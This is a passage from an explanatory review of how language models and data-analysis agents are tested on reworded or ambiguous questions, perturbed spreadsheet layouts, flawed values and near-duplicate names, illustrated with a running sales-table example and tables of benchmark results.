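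They describe the scores for these two groups as "exact match". In text-to-SQL, this term often means comparing the text of two queries, which can reject a correct query written differently. But this test compared results, ignored row order, and allowed extra columns and a 1 percent difference in numbers, so strict grading of equivalent queries doesn't explain the low scores.

The failures closely matched gaps in the training data. Synonyms did not lower the model's accuracy in a separate test, and the training questions had deliberately included varied synonyms. They had not included casual language, and the model answered only 12 percent of 34 informal questions correctly (one type began "yo how many"). It answered 70 percent of questions with a negation correctly, but none of the seven with a double negation. When tested on new constructs, it could chain familiar filters but failed every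 item that needed a ranking function or a conditional expression.

The 45.1 percent reflects more than rewording, because the group also includes multi-step questions and 13 questions labelled ambiguous. Results from a small model trained on 24 templates also don't carry over to a general-purpose agent. But testers can easily copy the method of separating the effect of wording from the difficulty of the task. If an agent fails an informal question, the tester asks for the same calculation in plain words, and a second failure suggests that the task is the problem.

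### Rewordings that make a question ambiguous

A rewording can also make other answers correct alongside the original one. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let f(q, D, K) be the set of SQL queries that correctly answer question q, given a database D and background notes K. Queries that always return the same result count as one. The question is ambiguous if the set has at least two members and unanswerable if it is empty.

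Their classification has five kinds of ambiguity, which could appear in questions about sales like this:

| Kind | Question | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Show sales to Harrow Tools and to Northgate in 2025 | Whether the year applies to both |
| Matching words to data | What were 2025 sales to Northgate? (columns for ordered and invoiced amounts) | Which column to add up |
| Vague word | List recent sales | How recent |
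| Missing knowledge about the user | What did my customers buy? | Who is asking |
| Conflicting notes | What were 2025 sales to Northgate? (two official definitions of a sale) | Which definition applies |

Names that fit several records cause trouble of their own, which near-duplicate tests cover.

Sullutrone and colleagues used language models to generate and check 7,145 answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions. Eight open models, with 7 to 122 billion parameters, then responded to a balanced selection in conversation with a simulated user. When the models had to classify each question themselves first, they asked for clarification in only 40.9 percent of the ambiguous cases, compared with 99.5 percent when they were given the correct category. With no category and only a general reminder that questions can be answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable, they asked in 66.9 percent. An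 incorrect label seems to be worse than none in this test, presumably because a model that has labelled a question answerable goes straight to answering it.

Asking didn't guarantee a correct result. Even with the correct category, the models answered only 32.3 percent of ambiguous questions correctly on the BIRD databases and 39.8 percent on Spider's. Some of those failures may be due to errors in the test, since two experts who reviewed a small sample judged just 75 percent of its reference queries correct.

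### Choosing a reading without saying so

Xu and colleagues studied a less visible failure, in which the model picks one valid reading of a question and doesn't mention the other. They built sets of three requests that differ in one phrase. On the sales table, a set could contain "What was the average amount of a single sale in 2025?" (27,500) and "What was the average of the customers' 2025 totals?" (55,000). The third request, "What were our average sales in 2025?", could mean either. A model that can answer the first two but gives only one figure for the third has left out a figure it was able to compute.

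The researchers kept 204 sets on 12 databases after two of them reviewed the candidates without seeing any model's answers. The prompt told the models to state important assumptions and to include SQL for other readings. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings of the open request in only 58 percent of the sets where it got both specific requests right. The figure was 48 percent for GPT-6 Sol, 31 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15 percent for GPT-6 Luna. The models mentioned that there was a choice in 38 to 70 percent of all sets. They did worst on ties. In 22 sets where several rows could share a top place, no model gave both readings more than once.

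Running the same question repeatedly is a poor way to find such choices. Five attempts at writing SQL produced both readings in at most 14 of 55 sets for any model. ABISS discards a reading as too dominant if most of its checking models produce it independently. Because models often default to the same reading, this rule probably removes some real ambiguities.

Xu and colleagues also rescored 79 BIRD questions on which the second reading changes the answer. Accepting either reading raised accuracy from 25 to 57 percent. However, some of these questions look like plain errors in BIRD. One asks how many banned cards have a white border. The reference answer is 258, which is a count of database rows, while all four models counted 89 cards, which seems to be what the question asks for.

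### Asking, or answering with a stated assumption

Existing products handle ambiguous questions differently. Xu and colleagues report, citing the products' documentation, that Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines to answer and suggests alternatives, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification when instructed to. *AMBISQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) aims to make clarifying questions less of a burden by offering multiple-choice options. For "the end of the Vietnam War", the user can choose between dates in 1973 and 1975, skip the question, or type something else.

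Xu and colleagues propose answering every reading of an ambiguous question at once. A first call to the model lists the possible readings, and separate calls answer up to four of them. In simulated conversations, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking the user to clarify first, and more conversations ended with the right answer. However, on AMBROSIA, an existing set of ambiguous questions, the two models tested found every reading for only 32 and 37 of 90 questions. The simulated user also always recognised the intended reading, whereas a busy manager may copy the first number and ignore the rest.

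When a question has two or three readings that are quick to compute, it seems better for the agent to answer and state its assumption than to ask the user. For the average sales question, one sentence can give both figures, 27,500 per sale and 55,000 per customer. Asking makes more sense when only the user has the missing fact, as with "my customers", or when there are too many readings to list. An agent that produces a report overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to state its assumption or leave the figure out.

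An ambiguous question can have several acceptable responses, and the tester also has to write the user's reply in case the agent asks for clarification. For "How is Northgate Supply doing?", a good answer might report 2025 sales of 80,000 and add that the table has no other year for comparison. A tester who accepts only a clarifying question would wrongly fail this answer.

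## Misleading table layouts and contents

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the file. In each version of the sales table below, Northgate Supply Ltd's 2025 purchases still total 80,000, but an agent that makes one hasty assumption about the file will get a different total.

| Change | The altered file | Hasty calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row order | Harrow Tools moves to the top | Add the first three rows | 95,000 |
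| Unit | The column "sales (thousands)" holds 40, 25 and 15 | Ignore the header | 80 |
| Encoding | The amounts are text, such as "40,000" | Skip whatever won't convert to a number | 0 |
| Sheets | The 40,000 and 25,000 are on one sheet, the 15,000 on another | Read only the first sheet | 65,000 |
| Extra row | "Subtotal Northgate Supply Ltd, 80,000" follows the three sales | Add every row with "Northgate" in the name | 160,000 |

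ROBUT, the 2023 set of altered table questions, already had ten kinds of human-made change. It tested systems that answer a question about a table directly, without a longer analysis, and it had no items that called for a refusal. In TrustDABench, Shi and colleagues gave eight models a sandbox for running code and 1,135 items with answer-preserving changes. These are the attack success rates for the two source collections, counting only items whose clean version the model got right:

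| Model | AIDABench-QA | DABench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.76% | 6.44% | 9.10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.27% | 9.85% | 10.56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.78% | 7.56% | 11.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.90% | 7.18% | 12.04% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.42% | 9.93% | 13.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.01% | 9.44% | 13.23% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21.43% | 12.16% | 16.79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.93% | 39.04% | 36.99% |

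GPT-5.5, the best of the eight at refusing unanswerable questions, is only sixth here.

Seven of the eight models did better on DABench than on AIDABench-QA. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' abilities and the structure of the two collections. A simpler explanation is that the two collections were changed in different ways. The two most damaging operators account for 125 of the 672 AIDABench-QA items but only 3 of the 463 from DABench. The average therefore combines two rather different tests, and the first column is more relevant to a tester who works mostly with Excel workbooks.

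### Order, units and encodings

Shuffling rows, shuffling columns and renaming headers had little effect on performance, even though each shuffle had to move at least 80 percent of the rows or 60 percent of the columns. An agent that runs code usually selects Northgate's rows by name and the sales column by its header, so their positions don't matter. Shuffling is still a useful control, because an agent that fails on a shuffled table is probably relying on position.

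Renaming a header takes more care than shuffling, because few business terms are exact synonyms. Under TrustDABench's rules, two names are not synonyms if one table could naturally have both as separate columns. "Supplier" and "service provider" fail this check. "Sales" and "revenue" would probably fail it too, since a company's revenue can include rent.

Only 15 TrustDABench items change the unit, too few to say much about such changes. More items change the encoding, by writing numbers as text with thousands separators, turning decimals into percentages, or putting dates and true-or-false values in another form. If pandas directly adds the text amounts "40,000", "25,000" and "15,000", it joins them into "40,00025,00015,000", which is obviously wrong. If the program first converts them with the option that turns failures into blanks, all three amounts become blank and the total is 0. The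 continental European form "40.000" is more dangerous, because Python reads it as 40 without raising an error. The total is then 80, which could be mistaken for a figure in thousands.

### The same data in another form

A table in long form has a separate row for each customer and year, while one in wide form has a single row for each customer and a column for each year. Converting a table from one form to the other should lose no information, but a tester can easily spoil a test item by doing so. The sales table has three Northgate rows for 2025, and a wide table has only one cell for them. In pandas, `pivot` stops with an error, but `pivot_table` by default fills the cell with the average, 26,667, so the total of 80,000 can no longer be calculated from the file. TrustDABench allows the conversion only if each combination of keys occurs once, and forbids removing duplicates by adding or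 averaging. The sales table would be eligible if it had a column of invoice numbers.

Splitting one table into several can cause a similar problem. Suppose the tester puts ids and names in a customer file, and ids, years and amounts in a sales file. If the customer file keeps all three Northgate rows, joining the files on the id matches every Northgate sale with all three, and the total comes to 240,000. TrustDABench's rules require the join to reproduce the original table exactly. The answer must also require more than one file, since otherwise the agent could ignore the split.

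Programs can also misread spreadsheets with layered headers. For example, a heading "2025" may span two columns, with "sales" and "returns" in the row beneath it. By default, pandas takes only the top row as the header. It names the first of the two columns "2025", gives the second a placeholder name such as "Unnamed: 2", and reads "sales" and "returns" as data.

Rearranging the sheets of an Excel workbook was the second most damaging change for seven of the eight models, though its effect varied a lot between models. TrustDABench gives this change the same difficulty level as the other three in this group: wide and long form, split tables and layered headers. The group as a whole did slightly less damage than changes of unit and encoding, so the other three must have been fairly mild, probably because code written for the old layout often fails visibly on the new one. A program that looks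 for a "year" column in a wide table stops with an error, and the agent can check the table again. But pandas reads only the first sheet of a workbook by default, so a program that misses the second sheet returns 65,000 without an error.

The form of the data mattered far more for systems that translate a question into a single SQL query. In *Same Content, Different Representations*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) rewrote some columns as sentences without changing the content. In the sales table, one cell might then contain "Northgate Supply Ltd bought goods worth 40,000 in 2025" instead of separate cells for the name, amount and year.

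| System | Accuracy on ordinary tables | Accuracy with columns turned into sentences |
|---|---|---|
| XiYan (writes SQL) | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o writing SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Weaver (alternates between SQL and a language model) | 62.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o reading the table | 45.4% | 41.9% |

The SQL systems' scores fell by 30 to 45 points because a query can't add up a column that no longer exists. Models that read the tables directly lost very little, but their scores were lower to begin with. An agent with Python could first extract the amounts from the sentences, so current agents are probably less vulnerable than the SQL results suggest. The results still show that a system's good score can depend entirely on the tables being tidy.

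### Rows that are not observations

Extra rows that were not real records did the most damage to each of the eight models in TrustDABench. These rows can be summaries, samples, simulated records, or entries for checks and controls. The rules require each extra row to carry a marker in the table so that it can be recognised. If no existing column can hold the marker, the constructor adds a column in which every genuine row has the same value, such as "observation". There can be at most a tenth as many extra rows as original ones, or five in a small table.

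Row position may explain why strong models fail even when the table labels the subtotal rows. TrustDABench always adds these rows below the real data, and agents often begin by printing the first five rows of a file. In that preview, the marker column repeats one word and looks useless, and the rows with a different label don't appear. A tester can check this explanation by making a second version with the same rows at the top. If the agent then gets the answer right, it understands subtotals but doesn't inspect the whole file.

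The set has only 64 of these items, so each model's failure rate is a rough estimate. All eight models failed most often on these items, which is stronger evidence, but they all faced the same ones, so a few faulty items would have raised every model's failure rate. Real spreadsheets can also be harder than this test. Many mark subtotals only with bold type, which pandas doesn't load along with the values.

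TrustDABench's most difficult level consists of these rows and added columns that resemble the right one. The attack success rate was 2.82 times as high at this level as at the easiest, and all eight models had a higher rate. The levels in between are less informative because only Qwen3.6 27B got worse at each successive level.

### Shifted columns and damaged characters

Some changes introduce errors that a careful reader can repair. Suppose the sales column slips down by one row. Northgate's first row is now blank, its other two rows show 40,000 and 25,000, Harrow Tools has 15,000, and the 30,000 sits at the bottom with no customer beside it. A program that filters by name returns 65,000 as Northgate's total. Someone who notices the gap and the stray number can move the column back up and get the correct total of 80,000.

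*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* tested nine kinds of repairable damage. Some disturb the layout, such as shifting cells, merging two rows or splitting one, and others disturb the contents, such as swapping 5 for S or exchanging the decimal and thousands separators. A program made 3,891 damaged versions of tables from WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. A language model discarded versions where the damage had removed the answer or didn't affect the calculation. Five people then reviewed the remaining 640 and kept 506, which came from 316 tables.

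Each model answered with and without a tool for running code, and with and without a warning. The warning told it to correct any inconsistencies, such as shifted rows or columns, before the analysis. These are the results from May 2026 for the two strongest models, with the table supplied as text:

| Model | Clean tables | Damaged, no warning | Damaged, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without code | 81.4% | 60.9% | 64.2% |
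| GPT-5.4 with code | 84.0% | 65.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without code | 88.0% | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with code | 87.6% | 78.9% | 84.5% |

The warning helped more when the models could run code, presumably because a model that spots a fault can then rewrite the table and calculate again. It is a fairly generous hint, though, since a user who knew that a column had shifted would fix the file before asking. Each set-up also has only one clean-table score, so the results can't show whether a warned model starts "repairing" tables that have no faults. A tester who tries such a warning should run it on the clean items too.

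The average combines very different results for sideways and vertical shifts. With code and the warning, Claude Opus 4.6 answered every item in which a row had slipped sideways, but only 57.4 percent of those in which a column had slipped up or down. GPT-5.4 answered 36.1 percent of the items with vertical shifts. Sideways shifts are easier to detect because they put a name where a number should be, which is visible in a single row. After a vertical shift, every cell still has the right type of content, and only the ends of the column look odd.

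Claude Opus 4.6 answered 43 of the 61 vertical-shift items correctly when it received only the file, and 35 when the prompt also included a text copy. Perhaps having to open the file made it examine the table more closely, but a difference of eight items is weak evidence.

### Missing and implausible values

A table with a good layout can still contain unusable values. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five kinds of flaw: missing values, bad entries such as -1 or "TEST", outliers, inconsistent formats, and contradictions between cells, such as a taxi ride that ends before it begins. Experts wrote 260 functions that insert flaws and 53 tasks based on 27 source tables, which the paper's introduction counts as 53 datasets.

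Each RADAR function changes at most 10 percent of the rows and produces both a flawed table and a repaired one. The correct answer is the one computed from the repaired table. It can differ from the answer for the original table because the repair may drop a row. RADAR's contradictions always have an accepted repair, unlike TrustDABench's conflicting values.

| Table | o4-mini without code | o4-mini with code | GPT-4.1 without code | GPT-4.1 with code |
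|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.0% | 100% | 17.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing values | 49.1% | 50.9% | 13.2% | 37.7% |
| Bad entries | 58.5% | 54.7% | 11.3% | 41.5% |
| Outliers | 56.2% | 83.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Inconsistent formats | 73.6% | 79.2% | 28.3% | 73.6% |
| Contradictions | 32.1% | 41.1% | 12.5% | 30.4% |

Gu and colleagues report in their introduction that o4-mini's performance with code drops by 59 percent on flawed tables. That figure is the fall from 100 to 41.1 percent on tables with contradictions, which lowered its score the most of the five kinds of flaw. Its unweighted average over all five is 61.8 percent, a fall of about 38 points. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. On the other hand, the researchers told every model to look out for all five kinds of flaw, which most users wouldn't do.

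RADAR and TrustDABench can grade the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose the 25,000 is blank and the question asks for Northgate's average sale in 2025. If the missing amount can't be worked out from the rest of the table, the agent should drop the row and answer 27,500 under RADAR's approach, but abstain under TrustDABench's rules. Both policies are defensible, and a tester can avoid the conflict by stating the policy in the question, such as "ignoring blank amounts".

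Larsen, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *V-FiLLM*, avoid the problem by altering only cells that the answer doesn't use. They build each question from a formula over cells in company accounts, such as revenue minus cost of goods sold for one company and year. A program calculates the answer from the formula, so it also has a list of the cells involved. It can then empty other cells, overwrite them with values such as a trillion or "ERROR", replace digits with similar-looking letters, or swap rows between companies. The correct answer stays the same, so nobody has to recalculate it. In the sales table, for example, the tester could change Harrow's 30,000 to any value.

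The guarantee covers only the numbers in the formula. The agent also needs Northgate's name and the year to find the right rows, so the tester has to protect them too. The method is also of little use for questions about a whole table, because they leave few cells unused.

Larsen and colleagues included the tables in the models' prompts. On tables resembling quarterly company reports, Gemma-31B's accuracy fell from 98.4 percent to between 78 and 85 percent under the four kinds of change, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell from 96.4 percent to between 70 and 78 percent. Each score on altered tables comes from 100 questions, and each score on unaltered tables from 250. Larsen and colleagues call look-alike characters the most effective change, but in their results emptied cells lowered accuracy more for both models and on both types of table.

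Changing the unit or scale had a much larger effect. On the same tables, Gemma-31B scored 3 percent and DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 22 percent. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly ignore unit labels. They may be right, but this change is not among the four kinds they describe, and a score of 3 percent could also result from a grader comparing answers in the new unit with a reference in the old one. A tester who sees a drop this large should read some of the failed answers before drawing a conclusion.

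A program that selects exact cells should be unaffected by most changes to cells it doesn't use, but not all. For example, if Harrow's amount becomes "ERROR" in a CSV file, pandas reads the whole sales column as text, and adding Northgate's three amounts then joins them as text to give "400002500015000".

### Why running code doesn't prevent misreadings

A language model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic or keep track of many rows itself. Without code, the models in RADAR tended to work through a table row by row, and their accuracy was nearly zero once a table reached 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Table size made little difference when they could run code. This explains how GPT-4.1's accuracy on clean tables could rise from 17.0 percent without code to 98.1 percent with it.

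The model still decides which rows, columns and units go into the program. In the subtotal example, Python adds 40,000, 25,000, 15,000 and 80,000 correctly, but the model should not have included the 80,000 subtotal. The results for o4-mini fit this explanation. Code removed its remaining errors on clean tables, but added less than two points on tables with missing values and lowered the score on tables with bad entries.

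Code helps with flaws that a standard command can handle. One line of pandas can delete every row with a blank, and an agent can write that line without working out why the blank is there. In RADAR tasks that required dropping rows, code raised o4-mini's accuracy from 49.0 to 67.6 percent. In tasks that required working out or replacing a value, accuracy fell from 47.6 to 44.8 percent with code. If the sales table also had columns for quantity and unit price, an agent could recover the missing 25,000 by multiplying them, but the standard command would delete the row and leave Northgate with 55,000.

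## Near-duplicate names, rows and columns

To total one customer's sales, an agent has to decide which rows belong to that customer and which column holds the amounts. Near-duplicates make both decisions harder. They come in four kinds:

| What looks alike | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One entity under several spellings | "Northgate Supply Ltd" and "NORTHGATE SUPPLY LTD." | Leaving out some of its sales |
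| Several entities under one name or nearly one name | Northgate Supply Ltd and Northgate Supplies Ltd | Adding another company's sales |
| Several rows for one fact | One invoice entered twice | Counting the invoice twice |
| Several columns with similar names | "sales" and "sales_incl_tax" | Adding up the wrong column |

An agent makes a false split when it treats different names for one entity as separate entities, and a false merge when it treats two entities as one. Looser name matching reduces false splits but increases false merges. A tester therefore needs items that can catch each error, because a test that only checks for false splits will favor the agent with the loosest matching.

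### Two customers called Northgate

The tester makes two edits to the sales table to test for both errors. The first renames Harrow Tools "Northgate Supplies Ltd" and changes its id from 205 to 141. The second changes the name in the 15,000 row to "NORTHGATE SUPPLY LTD." but leaves the id at 114.

| customer_id | customer | year | sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | Northgate Supply Ltd | 2025 | 40,000 |
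| 114 | Northgate Supply Ltd | 2025 | 25,000 |
| 114 | NORTHGATE SUPPLY LTD. | 2025 | 15,000 |
| 141 | Northgate Supplies Ltd | 2025 | 30,000 |

The question is still "What were total 2025 sales to Northgate Supply Ltd?" and the answer is still 80,000, because the ids show which rows belong together. The agent's total depends on how it selects the rows:

| Rows selected | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|
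| Id 114 | 80,000 | None |
| Exactly "Northgate Supply Ltd" | 65,000 | False split |
| Names starting with "Northgate Suppl", in capitals or not | 110,000 | False merge |
| Names starting with "Northgate Suppl", spelled exactly so | 95,000 | Both |

The tester can usually identify the error from the wrong number, without reading the agent's code. The exception is 110,000, which an agent gets either by combining the two Northgates or by forgetting to filter by customer, since every row now belongs to one of them. Adding an unrelated customer with sales of 7,000 fixes this, because the unfiltered total is then 117,000. The extra customer has to go into the clean table too.

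The amounts should also be chosen so that errors don't cancel out. If Northgate Supplies had bought 15,000 instead of 30,000, an agent that made both errors would leave out one 15,000, wrongly add the other, and pass with the correct total of 80,000.

Similarity scores don't reliably separate these names. A common score counts the single-character edits that turn one name into another. "Northgate Supply Ltd" is 3 edits away from the other company's name but 16 away from its own name in capitals with a full stop. Ignoring capitals reduces the second distance to 1, so the right name ranks first, but a program that accepts anything within 3 edits still merges the two companies.

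An agent can also get 80,000 without using the ids, by ignoring capitals and punctuation, which is a valid method here. Testing whether the agent uses the ids requires a name variant that can't be matched by cleaning up the text, such as a former company name recorded under id 114.

### Without the customer ids

If the tester now deletes the id column, most analysts would still accept the version with capitals and a full stop as a variant of the same name. "Northgate Supplies Ltd" is less clear, because it could be another company or a clerical error. The total is 80,000 if it is another company and 110,000 if it isn't, and the table doesn't show which is correct.

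As with other questions that have two readings, the agent should give both figures. Giving only 80,000 is a reasonable guess, but it hides an assumption that changes the figure by 30,000.

Counting this as an evidence-breaking item is risky, because nearly everyone who sees the altered table without being told about the edit may answer 80,000. A cleaner version keeps the id column, blanks the id in the 15,000 row and shortens the name in that row to "Northgate". The row could then belong to either company, so Northgate Supply's total could be 65,000 or 80,000. Before using this version, the tester should check that no address, tax number or invoice reference elsewhere in the files identifies the buyer.

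### How well models match records

Much of the evidence on similar names comes from record matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Human analysts judged about two-thirds of the pairs.

One pair consists of two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national ID numbers, fathers and home cities. A rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used in production gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

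Smith and colleagues report precision, the share of claimed matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches found. Subtracting each from 100 percent gives the two kinds of error:

| Matcher | Claimed matches that were false merges | True matches missed (false splits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 15.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic prompt | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, optimised prompt | 2.0% | 6.0% |
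| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, basic prompt | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, optimised prompt | 1.4% | 2.1% |

For both language models, a different prompt reduced false merges but increased false splits. A developer who changes an agent's instructions after a false merge should therefore expect some new false splits and test for them.

The rule-based matcher was worse at telling different entities apart than the table suggests. Its precision, recall and overall accuracy of 85.5 percent together imply that it accepted about six in ten non-matching pairs as matches. The pairs were difficult because an earlier filter had removed records with little in common.

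GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99.0 percent, but always answering "match" would score 87.0 percent. About a third of the pairs are also automatic matches, such as two records of the same political post that the database merged after analysts matched the people holding it. The language models' typical weakness was matching names across writing systems, such as Cyrillic and Latin, which tends to cause false splits.

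Matching pairs is easier than the agent's job. A matching model gets two records and has to say whether they match, whereas an agent adding up sales first has to notice that two names might refer to the same company. It must also combine its decisions into groups, which Smith and colleagues leave outside their benchmark. Suppose an agent links "Northgate Supply Ltd" to "Northgate Supply", "Northgate Supply" to "Northgate Supplies", and "Northgate Supplies" to "Northgate Supplies Ltd". Each link looks plausible, but if the middle one is wrong, the agent merges all the sales of two companies.

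Researchers had already seen language models merge identities in ordinary text. *AmbigDocs* (2024) used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to find documents about different people or things with the same name, then asked questions containing that name. Models often gave ambiguous answers or combined facts about different entities. The test didn't involve tables or calculations, so it shows that false merges occur in text but doesn't measure how often they occur in data analysis.

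### Company names in a financial database

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, a system in commercial use that turns questions about companies into SQL. Its main data tables identify companies only by number, so FLINT has to turn "Nvidia" into the right id before it can write a working filter. The database has more than 20 million entities, and Sehanobish and colleagues consider approximate text matching unreliable at that scale. They use a separate service to identify the company.

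Even with this service, wrong links between names and ids contributed to 16 of the system's 117 wrong answers in a test of 359 questions. All 117 queries ran successfully. A query with the wrong company id returns real figures for the wrong company, so the mistake is hard to spot unless the user checks the company's name in the output.

This rate is for one system on one set of questions, and Sehanobish and colleagues don't report how many of the questions involved companies with similar names, so we can't use it to estimate how much a near-duplicate name adds to the risk.

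### Identifiers that differ between databases

Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six enterprises building data agents and found that the same entity often had differently formatted ids in different databases. They built this problem into the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions over 17 datasets. About 73 percent of the questions require the agent to reconcile mismatched ids.

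Some mismatches follow a simple pattern. A book may be `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in another, and an agent that spots the two prefixes can remove them. Others vary from row to row. In a dataset on US government spending, the researchers swapped look-alike characters, such as 0 and O or 5 and S, with a probability of about 0.1 per character. They did this separately in the table of contracts and the table of recipients. If an id has ten characters that can be swapped, its two copies match only about 14 percent of the time (0.82 to the power of 10). Joining the tables on exact ids would lose most of the contracts without any error message.

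Ma and colleagues tested three agents that could query databases and run Python, with five attempts per question. GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48 percent. These scores don't isolate the effect of mismatched ids, because most questions also require extracting values from free text and many need specialist knowledge. There is no version of the questions with matching ids for comparison.

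In the government spending data, at least, noticing the corruption was a separate obstacle from solving it. Agents given hints describing how the researchers had altered the data made many tool calls to work out the ids row by row. Without the hints, agents never discovered the corruption, made fewer calls and returned wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average fell from 53.5 calls per attempt with hints to 39.4 without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 48.9 to 22.7.

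Warnings can also make an agent's answers worse. On one question about customer records, an agent found the correct answer, then changed it because of a hint about corrupted ids that didn't apply to that question. Over the whole benchmark, removing the hints raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by one or two points and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by four.

The `music_brainz_20k` dataset probably comes closer to the Northgate problem. Its name is almost the same as that of a collection of song records that Smith and colleagues list among existing record-matching tests. If it is the same collection, one song can appear in several records, and an agent that finds only one will miss part of the song's revenue. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 11 of 15 attempts (73 percent), GPT-5.5 in 10 (67 percent) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2 (13 percent), but these attempts cover only three questions.

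There is little direct evidence on full agents, because none of the studies described here gave an agent that can run code the same question with and without a near-duplicate name and reported the difference. Record matching shows that models can judge whether two records refer to the same thing when given the pair, and the government spending example shows that agents can miss a mismatch nobody has pointed out. Finding out how often an agent would report 65,000 or 110,000 for Northgate requires running the test.

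### Several rows for one fact

Repeated rows raise a different question, since the agent may know exactly which customer a row belongs to and still count a sale twice. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, copied randomly chosen rows to random places in the same table and expected models to ignore the copies. These are the results for two small models on tables of about 2,000 tokens:

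| Task and model | Correct without copies | Correct with copies | Mentioned the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 20% | 27% |
| Sum, Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 31% | 8% |
| Average, Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 17% | 11% |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 20% | 6% |

Accuracy fell by roughly half in three of the four cases. Some of the drop may be due to length, because extra rows make a table longer and these models get worse as tables grow. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on sums fell from 52 percent on tables of 1,000 tokens to 16 percent on tables of 4,000. Adding the same number of new, irrelevant rows would have separated the effect of length from that of duplication. The prompt also told the models that each question had only one correct answer, which may have discouraged them from mentioning problems in the data.

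Both models read the table in the prompt and had no tool for running code. An agent with pandas can remove identical rows with `drop_duplicates()`, so the figures are a poor guide to its performance. But the command can also remove real sales. If Northgate bought goods for 25,000 twice, the sales table would show two identical rows, and removing one would make the total 25,000 too low.

The sales table has no column that distinguishes a repeated entry from a repeat purchase, so if a tester copies the 25,000 row, the correct total could be 80,000 or 105,000. Adding an invoice number removes the ambiguity. In a table that should have one row per invoice, two rows with the same invoice number are one sale entered twice, while two rows with different numbers are separate sales even if everything else matches. Both versions are worth testing, because an agent that never removes rows passes the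 version with different numbers, and an agent that always does may pass the other.

Duplicates are harder to remove when the rows aren't identical. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng et al., 2025), a benchmark of data engineering and analysis tasks, gives an example in which account A001 has two rows, both marked as the most recent version. When a program joins the accounts to their advertising spending, it counts A001's 10,000 twice. In the next table, the company total is then 35,000 instead of 25,000, and the average per account is 17,500 instead of 12,500. If the two rows differ in even one field, such as the time of the last update, `drop_duplicates()` with its default settings keeps both. The program has to choose one row per account before the join.

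Lei and colleagues planted duplicates of this kind to expose weaknesses in the agents' pipelines. The example shows how the error spreads, but Lei and colleagues report no failure rate for duplicates alone. The agents were also building tables for later use rather than answering questions about an existing table.

### Columns with similar names

FLINT's results suggest that similar columns deserve at least as much attention as similar company names. Of its 117 wrong answers, 71 used the correct tables but the wrong set of columns. Some were harmless, with the right values but one column too many or too few. In the real mistakes, the system chose the wrong measure or returned an id instead of the value. "Stock price", for example, could mean the last closing price, a closing price adjusted for later events such as share splits, or a set of opening, high, low and closing prices.

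The same difficulty affects labels stored in rows. FLINT's company database has 11,412 financial measures, each with its own id, including separate entries for total revenue and net revenue. Sehanobish and colleagues adapted two text-to-SQL methods, DAIL-SQL and DIN-SQL, and gave them the component that looks up candidate ids. These methods still chose all the necessary ids in only 21 to 29 percent of queries, compared with 94 and 75 percent for FLINT on its two datasets. FLINT's prompts also included rules from financial experts on which measure to use, so finding the candidates was evidently not enough without knowing how to choose between them.

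A tester can add a near-duplicate column to the sales table. For example, if the existing "sales" column excludes tax, the tester can add "sales_incl_tax", with values of 48,000, 30,000 and 18,000 for Northgate. An agent that uses the new column reports a total of 96,000. That answer is defensible if the agent states that the total includes tax, because the question "What were total 2025 sales to Northgate Supply Ltd?" is ambiguous about tax.

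TrustDABench's rules prevent this by requiring the question itself to exclude the look-alike column. In the example, the question must say "sales excluding tax" in both the clean and the altered item. The question about schools "in Fresno" would fail this requirement because either the city or the county column could apply. A description of the columns should also state that "sales" excludes tax, since the agent can't reliably infer this from the name.

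The rule limits where a tester can use the operator, because many questions are too short to rule anything out. This limit is reasonable, since adding a plausible column to a vague question mostly tests whether the agent guesses the same meaning as the tester.

If both columns have the same header, the wording of the question can't identify which one is meant, and the item becomes evidence-breaking unless something else distinguishes them. When pandas reads a CSV file with two columns called "sales", it renames the later one "sales.1". Code that selects "sales" gets the first column without raising an error.

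### Avoiding accidental collisions

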